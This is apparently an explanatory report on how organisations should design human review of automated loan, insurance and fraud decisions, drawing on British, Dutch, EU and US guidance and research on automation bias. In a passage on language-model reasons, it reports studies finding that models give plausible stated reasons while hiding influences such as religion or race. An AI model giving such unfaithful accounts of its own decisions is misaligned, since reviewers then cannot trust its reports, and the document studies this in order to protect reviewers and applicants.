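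Penalties are harder to remove because the bank has good reason to check its reviewers' work. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks assessors should not be punished for mistakes they make when overruling the algorithm, but accepts that organisations need to judge the quality of assessors' decisions. However, a lender sees only one kind of reviewer mistake. If a reviewer grants a loan and the borrower defaults, the bank loses money and can find out who approved it. If a reviewer wrongly upholds a refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and repays another lender, and the bank never finds out. Over time, reviewers will learn that upholding refusals is safer for them.

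To correct this, the bank can have a second reviewer reassess a random sample of the refusals he upheld, without seeing his answers. It should judge him on whether his reasons fitted what was in the file, not on whether a particular borrower defaulted, since some borrowers who are good risks still default. He needs to know how he will be judged before he starts. The Dutch regulator warns that checks can themselves discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm if they believe that managers look only at people who disagree with it.

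### Who should reconsider the decision

The guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute and the American rules for Medicare Advantage appear to disagree about whether a reviewer should have been involved in the original decision. Under the British guidance, one person involved in the review "should have implemented the decision". Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. If a plan refuses to cover a treatment, the patient can ask it to reconsider, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and responsibility for reconsiderations* requires the reconsideration to be done by someone who had no part in the refusal. If the plan refused because it thought the treatment medically unnecessary, that person must be a physician with suitable expertise.

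A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also requires a physician or other qualified health professional to review a case before the plan issues a medical-necessity refusal. A patient who appeals therefore gets a second clinician's opinion.

The main argument for involving the original decision-maker is that he knows the case. In the AI-assisted version of the loan example, the loan officer who refused the woman can explain that he discounted her bonus because she had been paid it only once, even if he didn't write that down. If he misread a date, he may see the mistake as soon as someone points to it. He can also decide quickly whether a new document would have changed his mind. Having to face the people he has refused may also make him more careful next time, a benefit the bank loses if another team handles all the complaints.

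But a loan officer who reviews his own decision also has a reason to find that he was right. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, business students chose which division of a company to fund and then learned that it had done badly. They then gave it more money than students who had inherited somebody else's choice. The students were playing a role and had little to lose, while a loan officer may be worried about his appraisal. Even an officer with no pride at stake will tend to read the file the same way again, for example by treating a gap in someone's employment as a sign of unreliability.

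A colleague who is new to the case is more likely to notice that kind of mistake in judgement. But he takes longer, because he has to read everything, and he is less likely than the original officer to catch slips and missing facts, including what the officer knew but didn't record. Both will probably miss an error in the bank's own policy. If the bank tells all its staff to ignore income from agency work, an agency nurse will get the same answer from either of them.

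The two sets of rules conflict less than they seem to, since the British guidance allows the loan officer to supply information while a colleague decides. The colleague should read the file and note a provisional view before he hears the officer's account, so that the account doesn't influence his reading. Then he can ask about the bonus. This takes a little longer than either method alone, but the extra time is worthwhile for a decision about someone's home, job or medical treatment.

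A reviewer who took no part in the original decision may still not be independent. If he reports to the officer who refused the loan, he may not want to tell her that she made a mistake. A federal regulation, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, sets out who may decide patients' grievances against some American health plans that combine Medicare with Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes. It excludes anyone involved at an earlier stage and any subordinate of such a person. A bank could adopt the same rule and would only need to take some care in drawing up the rota.

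A wholly automated refusal has no loan officer to exclude from the review, but people still chose the model and set the threshold. A reviewer whose manager is responsible for those choices may hesitate to reverse many decisions, since each reversal suggests that the manager chose badly. The review team should therefore report to someone other than the head of credit scoring. Its staff should also have no sales or savings targets. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its assessors not to decide for the policyholder too often. A second assessor at that firm would be under the same instruction, so reassigning the claim would not help the policyholder.

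The Medicare rules account for the limits of a colleague's independence. According to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*, a page by the federal agency that runs Medicare, a patient's first appeal goes to the health plan itself, which must send the case to an outside reviewer if it upholds its refusal. Original Medicare, which the government runs directly, has a similar first step, and the statute, as published by govinfo, bars anyone involved in the initial decision from carrying out the first reconsideration. A British borrower can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service after the bank's final response, and the reviewer should tell her so in the letter.

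Small organisations may struggle to find even a different person to review a decision. In a letting agency with three employees, one can reconsider another's decision, but a landlord who works alone has nobody to ask. He could swap contested cases with another landlord, though he would need to tell applicants and share no more of their data than necessary. If that is impractical, he should at least wait a day, read the applicant's evidence before his own notes, and write down what would change his mind.

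### How caseload sets the minutes

A manager who decides how many reviewers to employ also decides how long they can spend on each case, whether or not she thinks of it that way. The time available is:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes each can spend on reviews ÷ number of cases

One full-time reviewer has about 8,000 minutes a month, enough for the bank's 200 cases at 40 minutes each. If requests rise to 1,000 and the bank doesn't hire anyone, the reviewer has eight minutes a case. The reviews will get worse without anyone having decided that they should, and the written procedure will still describe a full reconsideration.

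When the reviewer had 40 minutes, perhaps he spent 12 reading the application and credit file, ten checking the customer's evidence, eight considering whether she could afford the loan and ten writing the letter. With only eight minutes for the whole case, he doesn't have time even to write the letter, so he will start using a standard paragraph. Upholding a refusal takes less work than approving a loan, so he will uphold most refusals.

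An average can also hide the difficult cases. Suppose four reviews in five take 25 minutes and the fifth takes 100, which averages 40. A reviewer with a quota of ten a day needs 400 minutes if two of them are hard, but 550 minutes, or more than nine hours, if four are. A fixed daily quota will lead him to hurry or avoid the hard cases, where a human is most likely to make a difference. The bank can use the average to plan staffing but shouldn't use it to set each reviewer's daily quota.

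A well-known example of reviewers spending too little time on cases comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors working for the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. Cigna's software, PxDx, checked whether the insurer accepted a test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case.

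Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said it used the procedure to speed up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that no patient went without care because it reviewed the requests after treatment. These are fair points about how much harm a refusal did, and a mismatched code on a cheap blood test doesn't need 40 minutes of a doctor's time. But the patient might have to pay for the test, and a doctor's signature suggested that a doctor had thought about his case. If Cigna believed that matching codes was good enough, it could have said that software refused the claim and offered a review to anyone who objected.

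In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in California over what their insurance plans promised, including that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge decides whether the patients have described a breach of the law, not whether their account is true. The case also won't determine how long an appeal reviewer should take, because Cigna's doctors were making the original decisions, not hearing appeals.

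No regulator has set a minimum time for a review, and a single figure could hardly suit both a blood test and a mortgage. An organisation can set its own minimum by timing a few experienced reviewers on real files with no quota. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly suggests going through the process with assessors several times. If the quickest careful review of a mortgage application takes 15 minutes, the bank should look into any that takes three. The short review may have an innocent explanation, such as a bank statement that settled the matter at once.

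### A reviewer who may only check the data

Some organisations might let a reviewer check only whether the data were entered correctly. The reviewer could then correct a typing error and have the system decide again, but could not otherwise change the decision.

This would fail the woman in the loan case, whose card balance was out of date but correctly entered. Letting the reviewer update old data might get her the loan, but it wouldn't help an applicant who is back on full pay after earning little last year on maternity leave. Her income for the year is correct and recent, but it is a poor guide to what she can repay.

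A narrow check is quick and consistent, and an applicant's charm doesn't affect the result. Many reviewers given wide discretion will use it unevenly, and some will favour people like themselves. A bank could sensibly start by checking the data for every request and correct any error the same day.

However, it falls short of the ICO's draft if it is the whole review, because the reviewer has no discretion and can't give weight to evidence that the system has no field for. The bank could give him discretion within limits, which the Dutch regulator accepts. It might allow him to approve loans of up to £10,000 on his own, require him to follow its affordability rules, and list the grounds on which he can depart from the score, including one for unforeseen circumstances. He would have to explain which ground applied, so a colleague could check that he treats similar applicants alike.

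### When a second AI system decides the appeal

An organisation with thousands of appeals might give them to a different AI system, which reads each customer's letter and documents, decides whether to change the outcome and drafts a reply for an employee to sign. The employee may have full authority to disagree and no earlier decision to defend, so this arrangement can look better than the Polish one.

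The second system may read a 90-page bank statement more thoroughly than a tired reviewer, and unlike the scoring software, it can process what the customer wrote. If it found a repayment to the card on 9 January and showed the reviewer the page, it would save him several minutes. But two systems built from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose the scoring software has wrongly refused 100 people. An appeal system that was wrong one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, would repeat about ten of the refusals. One trained on the same credit files and past decisions might repeat 70. The reviewer would feel surer of the answer because the two systems agreed, even though the second had added very little information.

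The customer has had the human review she was entitled to if the employee reads the evidence and reaches his own view before signing the draft, but not if he only signs it. In Britain, she could then also argue that the appeal result is itself a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, and that she can ask for a human to review that decision too. European platforms face a clearer rule, since the Digital Services Act bars them from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

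The order of work makes a large difference to a reviewer's independence. The Dutch regulator describes a method called cognitive forcing, in which assessors make some decisions before the algorithm does, and the organisation compares the answers. For appeals, the reviewer could read the evidence the system has gathered, record his own decision and only then see the system's recommendation. If the two differ, he can reconsider, and the record will show whether he changed his mind. This takes longer than signing a finished letter, so an organisation that bought the system to cut the time to 30 seconds will be reluctant to do it.

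An organisation could save time more safely by letting the system grant appeals without a person but not reject them. A user whose account is restored within a minute doesn't need a human reviewer, provided that restoring it by mistake wouldn't endanger anyone else. A lender would still have to check that the borrower could afford the loan. Staff could then spend their time on the appeals the system would have rejected.

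The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests planting cases with misleading outputs to see whether assessors notice. Each month, the bank could add four invented appeals to its 200, each with a draft refusal that the attached documents plainly contradict. If the reviewer signs all four refusals, the bank should stop describing its process as a human review until it has found out why.

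## What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can catch an error, planted or real, only if the file contains some trace of it. The ICO therefore wants organisations to give reviewers the system's data and to use systems that can produce an audit trail, a stored record of how a decision was made, including the key decision points. If the system compared alternatives, such as a smaller loan, the organisation should understand why the system did not prefer them.

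The ICO leaves organisations to turn this into an actual file. For a loan, the file would need nine items.

| Item in the file | What it lets the reviewer detect |
|---|---|
| Inputs, each with its source and date | A wrong, old or missing fact, or somebody else's record |
| Model version | A faulty release, or a new result that comes only from a change of model |
| Output, exactly as the model produced it | A mistake between the model and the decision letter |
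| Threshold | The wrong cut-off for this product, or a very narrow miss |
| Main factors and their size | A deduction that shouldn't apply, or a factor that stands in for something like sex or ethnicity |
| Uncertainty | A result that could easily have gone the other way |
| Known error rates | A kind of case in which the system often fails |
| Earlier human steps | A typing mistake, an earlier override, or the reviewer's own part in the decision |
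| The person's new evidence | Facts that the system never had |

The reviewer needs to see the source of each input because a value alone is hard to dispute. The reviewer can't tell from an entry reading "Missed payments: 1" who missed the payment. If the entry also gives the lender, the account and the address that the credit agency used to match it to the applicant, the reviewer may notice that the applicant left that address years earlier.

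The model version matters when the reviewer runs an application again. Suppose the bank replaces its model on 1 April and he then reruns a March application with one corrected figure. If the applicant now passes, the reviewer needs to know whether the correction or the new model changed the result. He can find out by running the corrected data through the old version as well.

A bank can estimate the uncertainty in an applicant's score by rebuilding its model on different samples of past customers and seeing how far the score moves. If it typically moves by 15 points, an applicant who missed the cut-off by 12 might have passed under an equally good model. That doesn't entitle the applicant to a loan, since the bank has to set a cut-off somewhere, but the reviewer should be more willing to let new evidence decide the case.

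Error rates are harder to get, because the bank never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. If six in 100 borrowers just above the cut-off fail to repay, the rate just below it is probably only a little higher, so most of the people refused there would have repaid. The bank could measure this rate by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off.

### One score and three ways to change the result

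The woman's case depends on a single date, so another invented applicant to the same bank is a more useful example here. The bank assesses him with a scorecard, a simple model that adds and subtracts fixed numbers of points.

| Scorecard entry | Points |
|---|---|
| Base score | 600 |
| Missed payment | −45 |
| Irregular income | −22 |
| Long tenancy | +15 |
| **Total** | **548** |
| Cut-off | 560 |

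A bank refuses an applicant because his score is 12 points too low. He asks for a review, and what the reviewer should do depends on what went wrong.

The missed payment may belong to the applicant's father, who has the same name and once lived at the same address. In that case, the reviewer corrects the data. Without the 45-point deduction the score is 593, and the loan passes. The reviewer doesn't have to form an opinion of the applicant, but does need to see where the entry came from. The bank should also report the mistake to the credit agency, or the next lender will refuse the applicant too.

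The data may instead be right but the model wrongly applied. Perhaps the man's employer pays him every four weeks, so he receives two wage payments in one month of the year, and the software classes this as irregular income. The reviewer removes the 22-point deduction, the score rises to 570, and the loan passes again. Other people paid every four weeks have presumably lost 22 points too, so the bank needs to fix the rule as well as this score.

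In a third version, the man missed the payment himself while he was in hospital. The data are right and the software has applied the scorecard properly, so 548 is the correct score. The reviewer can change the result only by using judgement, and has to decide whether a payment missed during an illness helps predict whether the man will repay this loan. If he paid promptly before and afterwards, the reviewer might make an exception and approve the loan at 548, citing the hospital letter.

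The reviewer should leave the score as it is and record the approval as an exception. If he deleted the missed payment to lift the score over 560, the applicant would get the same loan, but the record would be false, as it was in the Polish job centres. The bank would also misread its own figures, because repeated data corrections are a reason to question the credit agency, while repeated exceptions for illness suggest that the application form should ask about illness.

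### How feature attributions work, and how they mislead

A scorecard is easy to explain because its points add up. In a more complex model, the effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's income, the age of the account and many other inputs. A feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to one output. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the fullest published account of the Dutch regulator's draft on explanations, names two common tools for this, LIME and SHAP.

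LIME alters the applicant's data slightly many times, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula that roughly matches the model's output for similar applicants. SHAP starts from a baseline, usually the model's average output for a reference group. It then adds the applicant's facts one at a time and measures how far each one moves the score. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages each fact's effect over all possible orders, or estimates that average if there are too many. The baseline and the contributions add up to the applicant's score, so the result looks like a scorecard.

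An invented example with two facts shows that it isn't one. The baseline is 600, and an applicant with both a missed payment and irregular income scores 510. The table gives three models that would all produce this result.

| How the two facts combine | Score with missed payment only | Score with irregular income only | Score with both | Attribution to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 555 | 555 | 510 | −45 |
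| Each makes the other worse | 590 | 590 | 510 | −45 |
| Either is as bad as both | 510 | 510 | 510 | −45 |

In the model where each fact makes the other worse, the score falls by 10, from 600 to 590, if SHAP adds the missed payment first. If SHAP adds it after the irregular income, the score falls by 80, from 590 to 510. SHAP averages the two falls and attributes 45 points to the missed payment. The other two models give the same attribution, although their scores change differently as the facts are added.

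Suppose the reviewer finds that the missed payment belongs to someone else. If he adds the 45 points attributed to it back to 510, he gets 555 and upholds the refusal, because the cut-off is 560. But in the model where each fact makes the other worse, the correct score is 590 and the applicant should have passed. The reviewer should therefore use attributions to decide what to look at, then correct the data and rerun the model to get the new result.

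Attributions also depend on the reference group. If an applicant's income is average for that group, its attribution may be near zero, even if a higher income would have led to approval of the loan. When a model uses two closely related inputs, SHAP tends to divide the effect between them, so neither may seem important to a reviewer looking for discrimination. PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator cites an interdisciplinary study in which no available technique explained a decision completely enough for the person affected, so organisations may have to add their own information.

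### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have needed to be different for the decision to go the other way. To find one, the bank changes one input, leaves the others alone and runs the model again, repeating this until it finds a small change that takes the applicant over the cut-off. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by making the same change.

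The man with 548 points needs 12 more to pass. He would have passed without the missed payment or with a regular income, so the bank has two true counterfactuals and chooses which to give him. If its letter mentions only his income, he may send payslips and never find out about his father's missed payment. The reviewer should see every change that would have reversed the result on its own.

Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination, which is much worse than a data error. PPC Land describes a Finnish case from the Dutch draft in which software refused a man a loan. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A list of the model's most heavily weighted factors might not have shown this as clearly.

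But a counterfactual describes only how the model behaves, so it can be accurate without helping the reviewer judge whether the result was fair or sensible. Some counterfactuals also describe impossible changes, such as being five years younger, or changes that would alter other inputs. For instance, an applicant who moves to a cheaper flat loses the 15 points for his long tenancy.

### When a language model supplies the reasons

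The file may contain reasons written by the same language model that recommended refusal. These reasons are further output, not a record of how the model reached its recommendation. According to PPC Land, they don't count as a valid explanation under the Dutch draft because a language model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. The draft's example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. That explanation justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it.

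Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models leave out of their stated reasons. They tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For each possible influence they wrote two versions of the same application, differing only in that respect, and compared the decisions. When the decision changed, they checked whether the model had cited the difference as a reason. They counted an influence as hidden if its effect was statistically significant and the model cited it in no more than 30% of those cases.

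One sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, by 3.7 percentage points on 2,500 invented loan applications. When the sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. A reviewer who read either explanation alone would have found it reasonable.

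Hiring decisions show the same gap. In one setting in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), a model offered Black and female candidates 10 to 11% more interviews. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and reading its step-by-step reasoning did not reveal the bias. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) shows how this can happen, using GPT-3.5, a much older model. The test questions invited stereotypes about the candidates but also included weak evidence about each one, which the model could cite as its reason instead.

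These experiments don't show that stated reasons are usually false. The effects in the loan and hiring tests were mostly a few percentage points, many of the applications were synthetic, and models have changed since. But the reviewer can't tell a true account from a merely plausible one by reading it. He can check the claims in it, such as whether the debt figure is right. To find out whether the debt determined the decision, the bank has to change that figure and run the model again, preferably several times because the model may give different answers to the same question.

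A language model's summary of the file raises a similar problem. Arcuschin and colleagues tested stated reasons, so applying their findings to summaries is an inference, but a model that can describe the same debt in two opposite ways could also do so in a summary. A two-page summary of a 90-page file must also leave out most of the file, and the reviewer won't know whether the omissions include the payment that cleared the card. The bank can reduce the risk by withholding the recommendation from the model that writes the summary, linking every statement to a page, and having the reviewer open the original of anything the customer disputes.

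### Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

Experiments give little support to the idea that seeing the reasons for an output makes a reviewer better at noticing when it is wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Only some participants saw written explanations. They accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those without explanations. But participants overrode wrong advice in only about 38 to 40% of cases with or without explanations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

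The researchers also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when the two agreed, although the system was no more accurate in those cases. Disagreement between the assessments did not change their decisions. Using a second AI system to handle an appeal risks the same false reassurance.

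*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, compared tutors with members of the public recruited online. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw none of its suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes than those who saw them in any form. Among participants who saw only the AI's answer, tutors did better than the public but still got 66% of these questions wrong, compared with 75.5% for the public. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference.

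Participants in such experiments have little at stake and no customer's bank statement to check, so a professional reviewer might do better. But the results fit earlier research. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

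One likely reason is that an explanation usually supports the output. "Refused because of a missed payment" sounds just as convincing if the payment was somebody else's. According to the research that Mishra and colleagues review, whether people rely on AI advice depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently. The bank should therefore spend more effort on showing the credit entry, its source and the customer's statement side by side than on improving the paragraph that explains the score. Explanations are still worth having in the file because the reviewer can use them to find the entry to check.

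### Whether to judge the case before seeing the score

A bank could hide the original score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional view, and could do the same with a second AI system's recommendation.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this order directly in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool, either seeing its findings from the start or recording a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they were more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

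Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found a clearer benefit in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. They tested three ways of making participants think before accepting AI advice, one of which was to have them decide first. Taken together, these methods made participants less likely to rely on wrong advice than showing them the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and managers should expect similar complaints from reviewers.

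A persuasive explanation can still mislead people who have already made their own decision. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. When people without AI experience had chosen correctly and the AI was wrong, a written explanation led them to switch to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time. Those with AI experience were most vulnerable to bar charts, which misled them 59% of the time. They also switched only 47.1% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. All participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it first.

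The evidence is too thin to justify a strict rule for every review. If the dispute is about a fact, such as who missed a payment, the reviewer can look at the evidence and the score in any order. Assessing the case before seeing the score makes more sense when he has to exercise judgement, as in the hospital case. He already knows that the bank refused the loan, but the software can hide the score, the size of the shortfall and the reasons until he has written two sentences about the evidence. If he later changes his mind, he should write down which overlooked fact about the applicant changed it, and a low score does not count as one.

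### What the affected person is entitled to know

The reviewer works for the bank, which can show him its formula, cut-offs and fraud rules without making them public. If a vendor holds them, the bank has to arrange access. The applicant has a narrower right to information, which the Court of Justice defined on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and supplied information in which her credit standing looked very good. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this disclosure was inadequate, but the city of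 Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had done enough.

CK went to court again, and the judge appointed an expert, who listed what she should receive. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the account was true.

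The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that an affected person has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. A company still has this duty if its system is complicated. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown to CK.

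This rule is sensible for most people, who would get little from a formula, but the applicant can't easily verify a short explanation. She can check her own data, to which she has a separate right of access, but she has to trust the company about how it used them. The internal reviewer can compare the explanation with the audit trail, which is a strong reason to give him more information than she receives.

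The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't exclude access every time a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision had done. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court left the outcome of CK's own case to the Austrian court. By then, more than five years had passed since the first Austrian ruling. An internal review is much quicker, provided the reviewer can see the supposed secret.

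British courts don't have to follow the judgment, but the ICO similarly asks in its draft for a concise explanation of the reasons for the individual decision, including the factors that contributed to it, whether profiling was involved, and whether another organisation's data influenced the result.

### The Dutch draft guidelines on explanations

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied the judgment in its draft on explanations. The specific explanation a person can request should cover the data used as factors, how the algorithm weighted them in this case, and any intermediate steps such as scores or categories. Hogan Lovells report that the regulator recommends explaining decisions in two layers. The first gives the decision, its consequences, the most relevant data and the person's rights. The second, reached by clicking through, gives a fuller account of how the algorithm reached the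 result. Rights belong near the top because many people don't know they have them. In the regulator's survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five didn't know they could ask for a human to intervene.

The draft cites an Amsterdam court's view that "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. In its example of a bad explanation, a bank tells an applicant that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version says that the bank rejected the application and that the amount he asked for had the greatest effect on the decision.

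Organisations that let a language model write these letters need to check that it treats people alike. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally qualified job applicants with names suggesting a white man and a Black woman. The system rejects both. It tells him which experience he lacks and suggests reapplying, but tells her only that she doesn't appear to meet the requirements, so only he learns anything he could challenge. A fixed form with a space for each main factor would reduce this risk.

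The regulator also groups models by how easily people can explain them. Small decision trees and short lists of rules are easy to explain, and larger models may become clearer with attributions or counterfactuals. The regulator thinks no current technique sufficiently explains the most opaque models. An organisation must work out whether it can explain such a model before using it for automated decisions. A reviewer faced with an opaque model can still correct the data or make an exception, but will struggle to detect that the software has misapplied its own criteria, as it did with the four-weekly wages.

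The consultation closed on 26 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation*, 2026). The regulator planned to publish the guidance later that year, according to its workshop notice (CPDP, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*).

### Fraud detection and gaming

Banks have a serious objection to full explanations in fraud cases. Suppose software freezes an account whenever a customer uses a new phone to make three payments to new recipients within ten minutes. If the bank gives that rule to everyone whose account it freezes, fraudsters will learn to spread their payments over more than ten minutes, and honest customers will lose money.

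Under the Dutch draft, a bank may shorten an explanation if it can show a concrete risk of manipulation, but it may not refuse one altogether or rely on a general worry about fraud. It must tell the person that it has limited the explanation and why, and how to complain to the regulator and go to court. In Britain, money laundering law can also forbid banks to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicion.

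How much the bank needs to hide about a factor depends on whether people could change that factor without changing the risk. A fraudster can easily wait eleven minutes without becoming less of a risk, so the bank has good reason to keep the time limit secret. As with the card balance in the model notice, it has no such reason to hide that it counts missed payments.

In the frozen account case, the bank could tell the customer that it stopped three payments made from a new phone on 4 May, and name the recipients. She could then explain that she had replaced a broken phone and was paying a builder, a plumber and an electrician for the same job. She can say this without knowing about the ten minutes, but the reviewer needs that detail to judge whether her explanation accounts for what triggered the alert. He should also see how often the rule has frozen innocent customers' accounts. If 95 of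 the last 100 people it stopped turned out to be honest, he should be readier to believe her than the word "fraud" on his screen would suggest.

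## What a reviewer must be trained to do

A reviewer must know the field, understand the system's limits, and be able to judge when a general pattern does not fit one person. Suppose a fraud rule freezes a woman's account over three payments that she says went to a builder. Even if the reviewer learns that 95 of the last 100 frozen accounts belonged to honest customers, he still has to decide whether to release hers. To do that, he needs to know how people normally pay builders and what the rule can and can't detect, and he must judge whether her story accounts for the three payments.

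A reviewer should know the field as well as an organisation would expect of somebody who made these decisions without software. A credit reviewer should know that lenders can take weeks to report a cleared balance, and a benefits reviewer should know which fortnight a wage payment counts towards. This knowledge gives some protection against wrong outputs. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback reduced radiography students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

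Incorrect automated suggestions can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

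The organisation has to teach reviewers the system's limits itself, because no outside qualification covers its model. A reviewer with 20 years in lending won't know that a particular bank's software treats four-weekly wages as irregular income unless a colleague tells them. Reviewers will need further training whenever the bank changes the model.

Judgement about individuals is harder to teach. In an example from the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, and an assessor notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The data are correct, and lateness may often be a sign of poor work, but it isn't in this case. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. Reviewers also have to judge when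 to ask for more information. The Dutch regulator suggests that their training cover how such requests affect the person and what the alternatives are. The man who missed a payment while in hospital should not have to send his medical records if a discharge date would be enough.

### The ICO and Turing training programme

The ICO's *Task 5*, a chapter of the guidance written with The Alan Turing Institute, contains a training programme for "implementers", the people who use a model's output to reach a decision about someone. The programme is for AI-assisted decisions, but most of it suits reviewers of automated decisions equally well. In its 2026 draft, the ICO expects these reviewers to be trained but gives no syllabus.

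The programme first teaches implementers about two opposite biases, trusting a system too much and trusting it too little. It then covers basic statistics. Implementers should learn that a model's output is a generalisation from other people's data and is always uncertain. They should understand confidence intervals and error bars, and know that different measures of a system's performance can conflict.

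Software can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the people it refuses. Suppose a bank uses software to assess 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of whom would fail to repay. The software refuses 150 people, of whom 60 would have failed to repay and 90 would have repaid. It is right about 870 of the 1,000 applicants, so the bank can call it 87% accurate. But it is wrong about 60% of the people it refuses, and these are the people who ask for reviews. (Approving everybody would be 90% accurate, though the bank would then lend to all 100 people who would fail to repay.) A reviewer who has been told only the 87% figure will start each review believing that the refusal is almost certainly right.

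Implementers should also learn about common mistakes in weighing statistical evidence. People can trust a prediction too much because the past data were consistent, for example when a model built during years of steady employment is used in a recession. They can see significance in any cluster, even one that may be chance, such as four refusals in one street. They can also overlook social causes missing from the data, such as a factory closure that led to missed payments in one town.

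According to the guidance, implementers applying a result to an individual should use their knowledge of the field and of the person's circumstances to work out which of the model's correlations matter for that person, and treat the output as one piece of evidence. The guidance also tells trainers not to portray AI systems as human-like. This is good advice, since a reviewer who hears that the system "knows" the applicant may feel less entitled to disagree.

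Finally, implementers have to justify the outcome in terms the affected person can understand and assess. A loan applicant who is told only that "the system identified a higher risk" has nothing to dispute, so the explanation should give her facts she can check, such as "You have £150 a month left after rent and bills, and the repayments would be £190".

The syllabus is sensible, but an organisation could follow it without checking whether anyone had learned anything. The guidance recommends worked examples and continuing education, but does not specify a number of hours or require a test. Its checklist has organisations confirm that they have trained their implementers, which a bank could do after an afternoon of slide presentations.

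### Automation bias and automation distrust

The ICO divides automation bias into over-reliance, in which people stop looking for faults, and over-compliance, in which they defer to a result without checking it against their other information. In the loan case, a reviewer who over-relies on the software never opens the woman's card statement, because he sees nothing on his screen to suggest a problem with the data. One who over-complies opens it, sees that she cleared the balance on 9 January, and upholds the refusal anyway, assuming the score must reflect something else. The ICO warns that fear of blame for disagreeing can make over-compliance worse, as it did among the Polish job-centre clerks. Staff who always defer may also lose the ability to do the task themselves.

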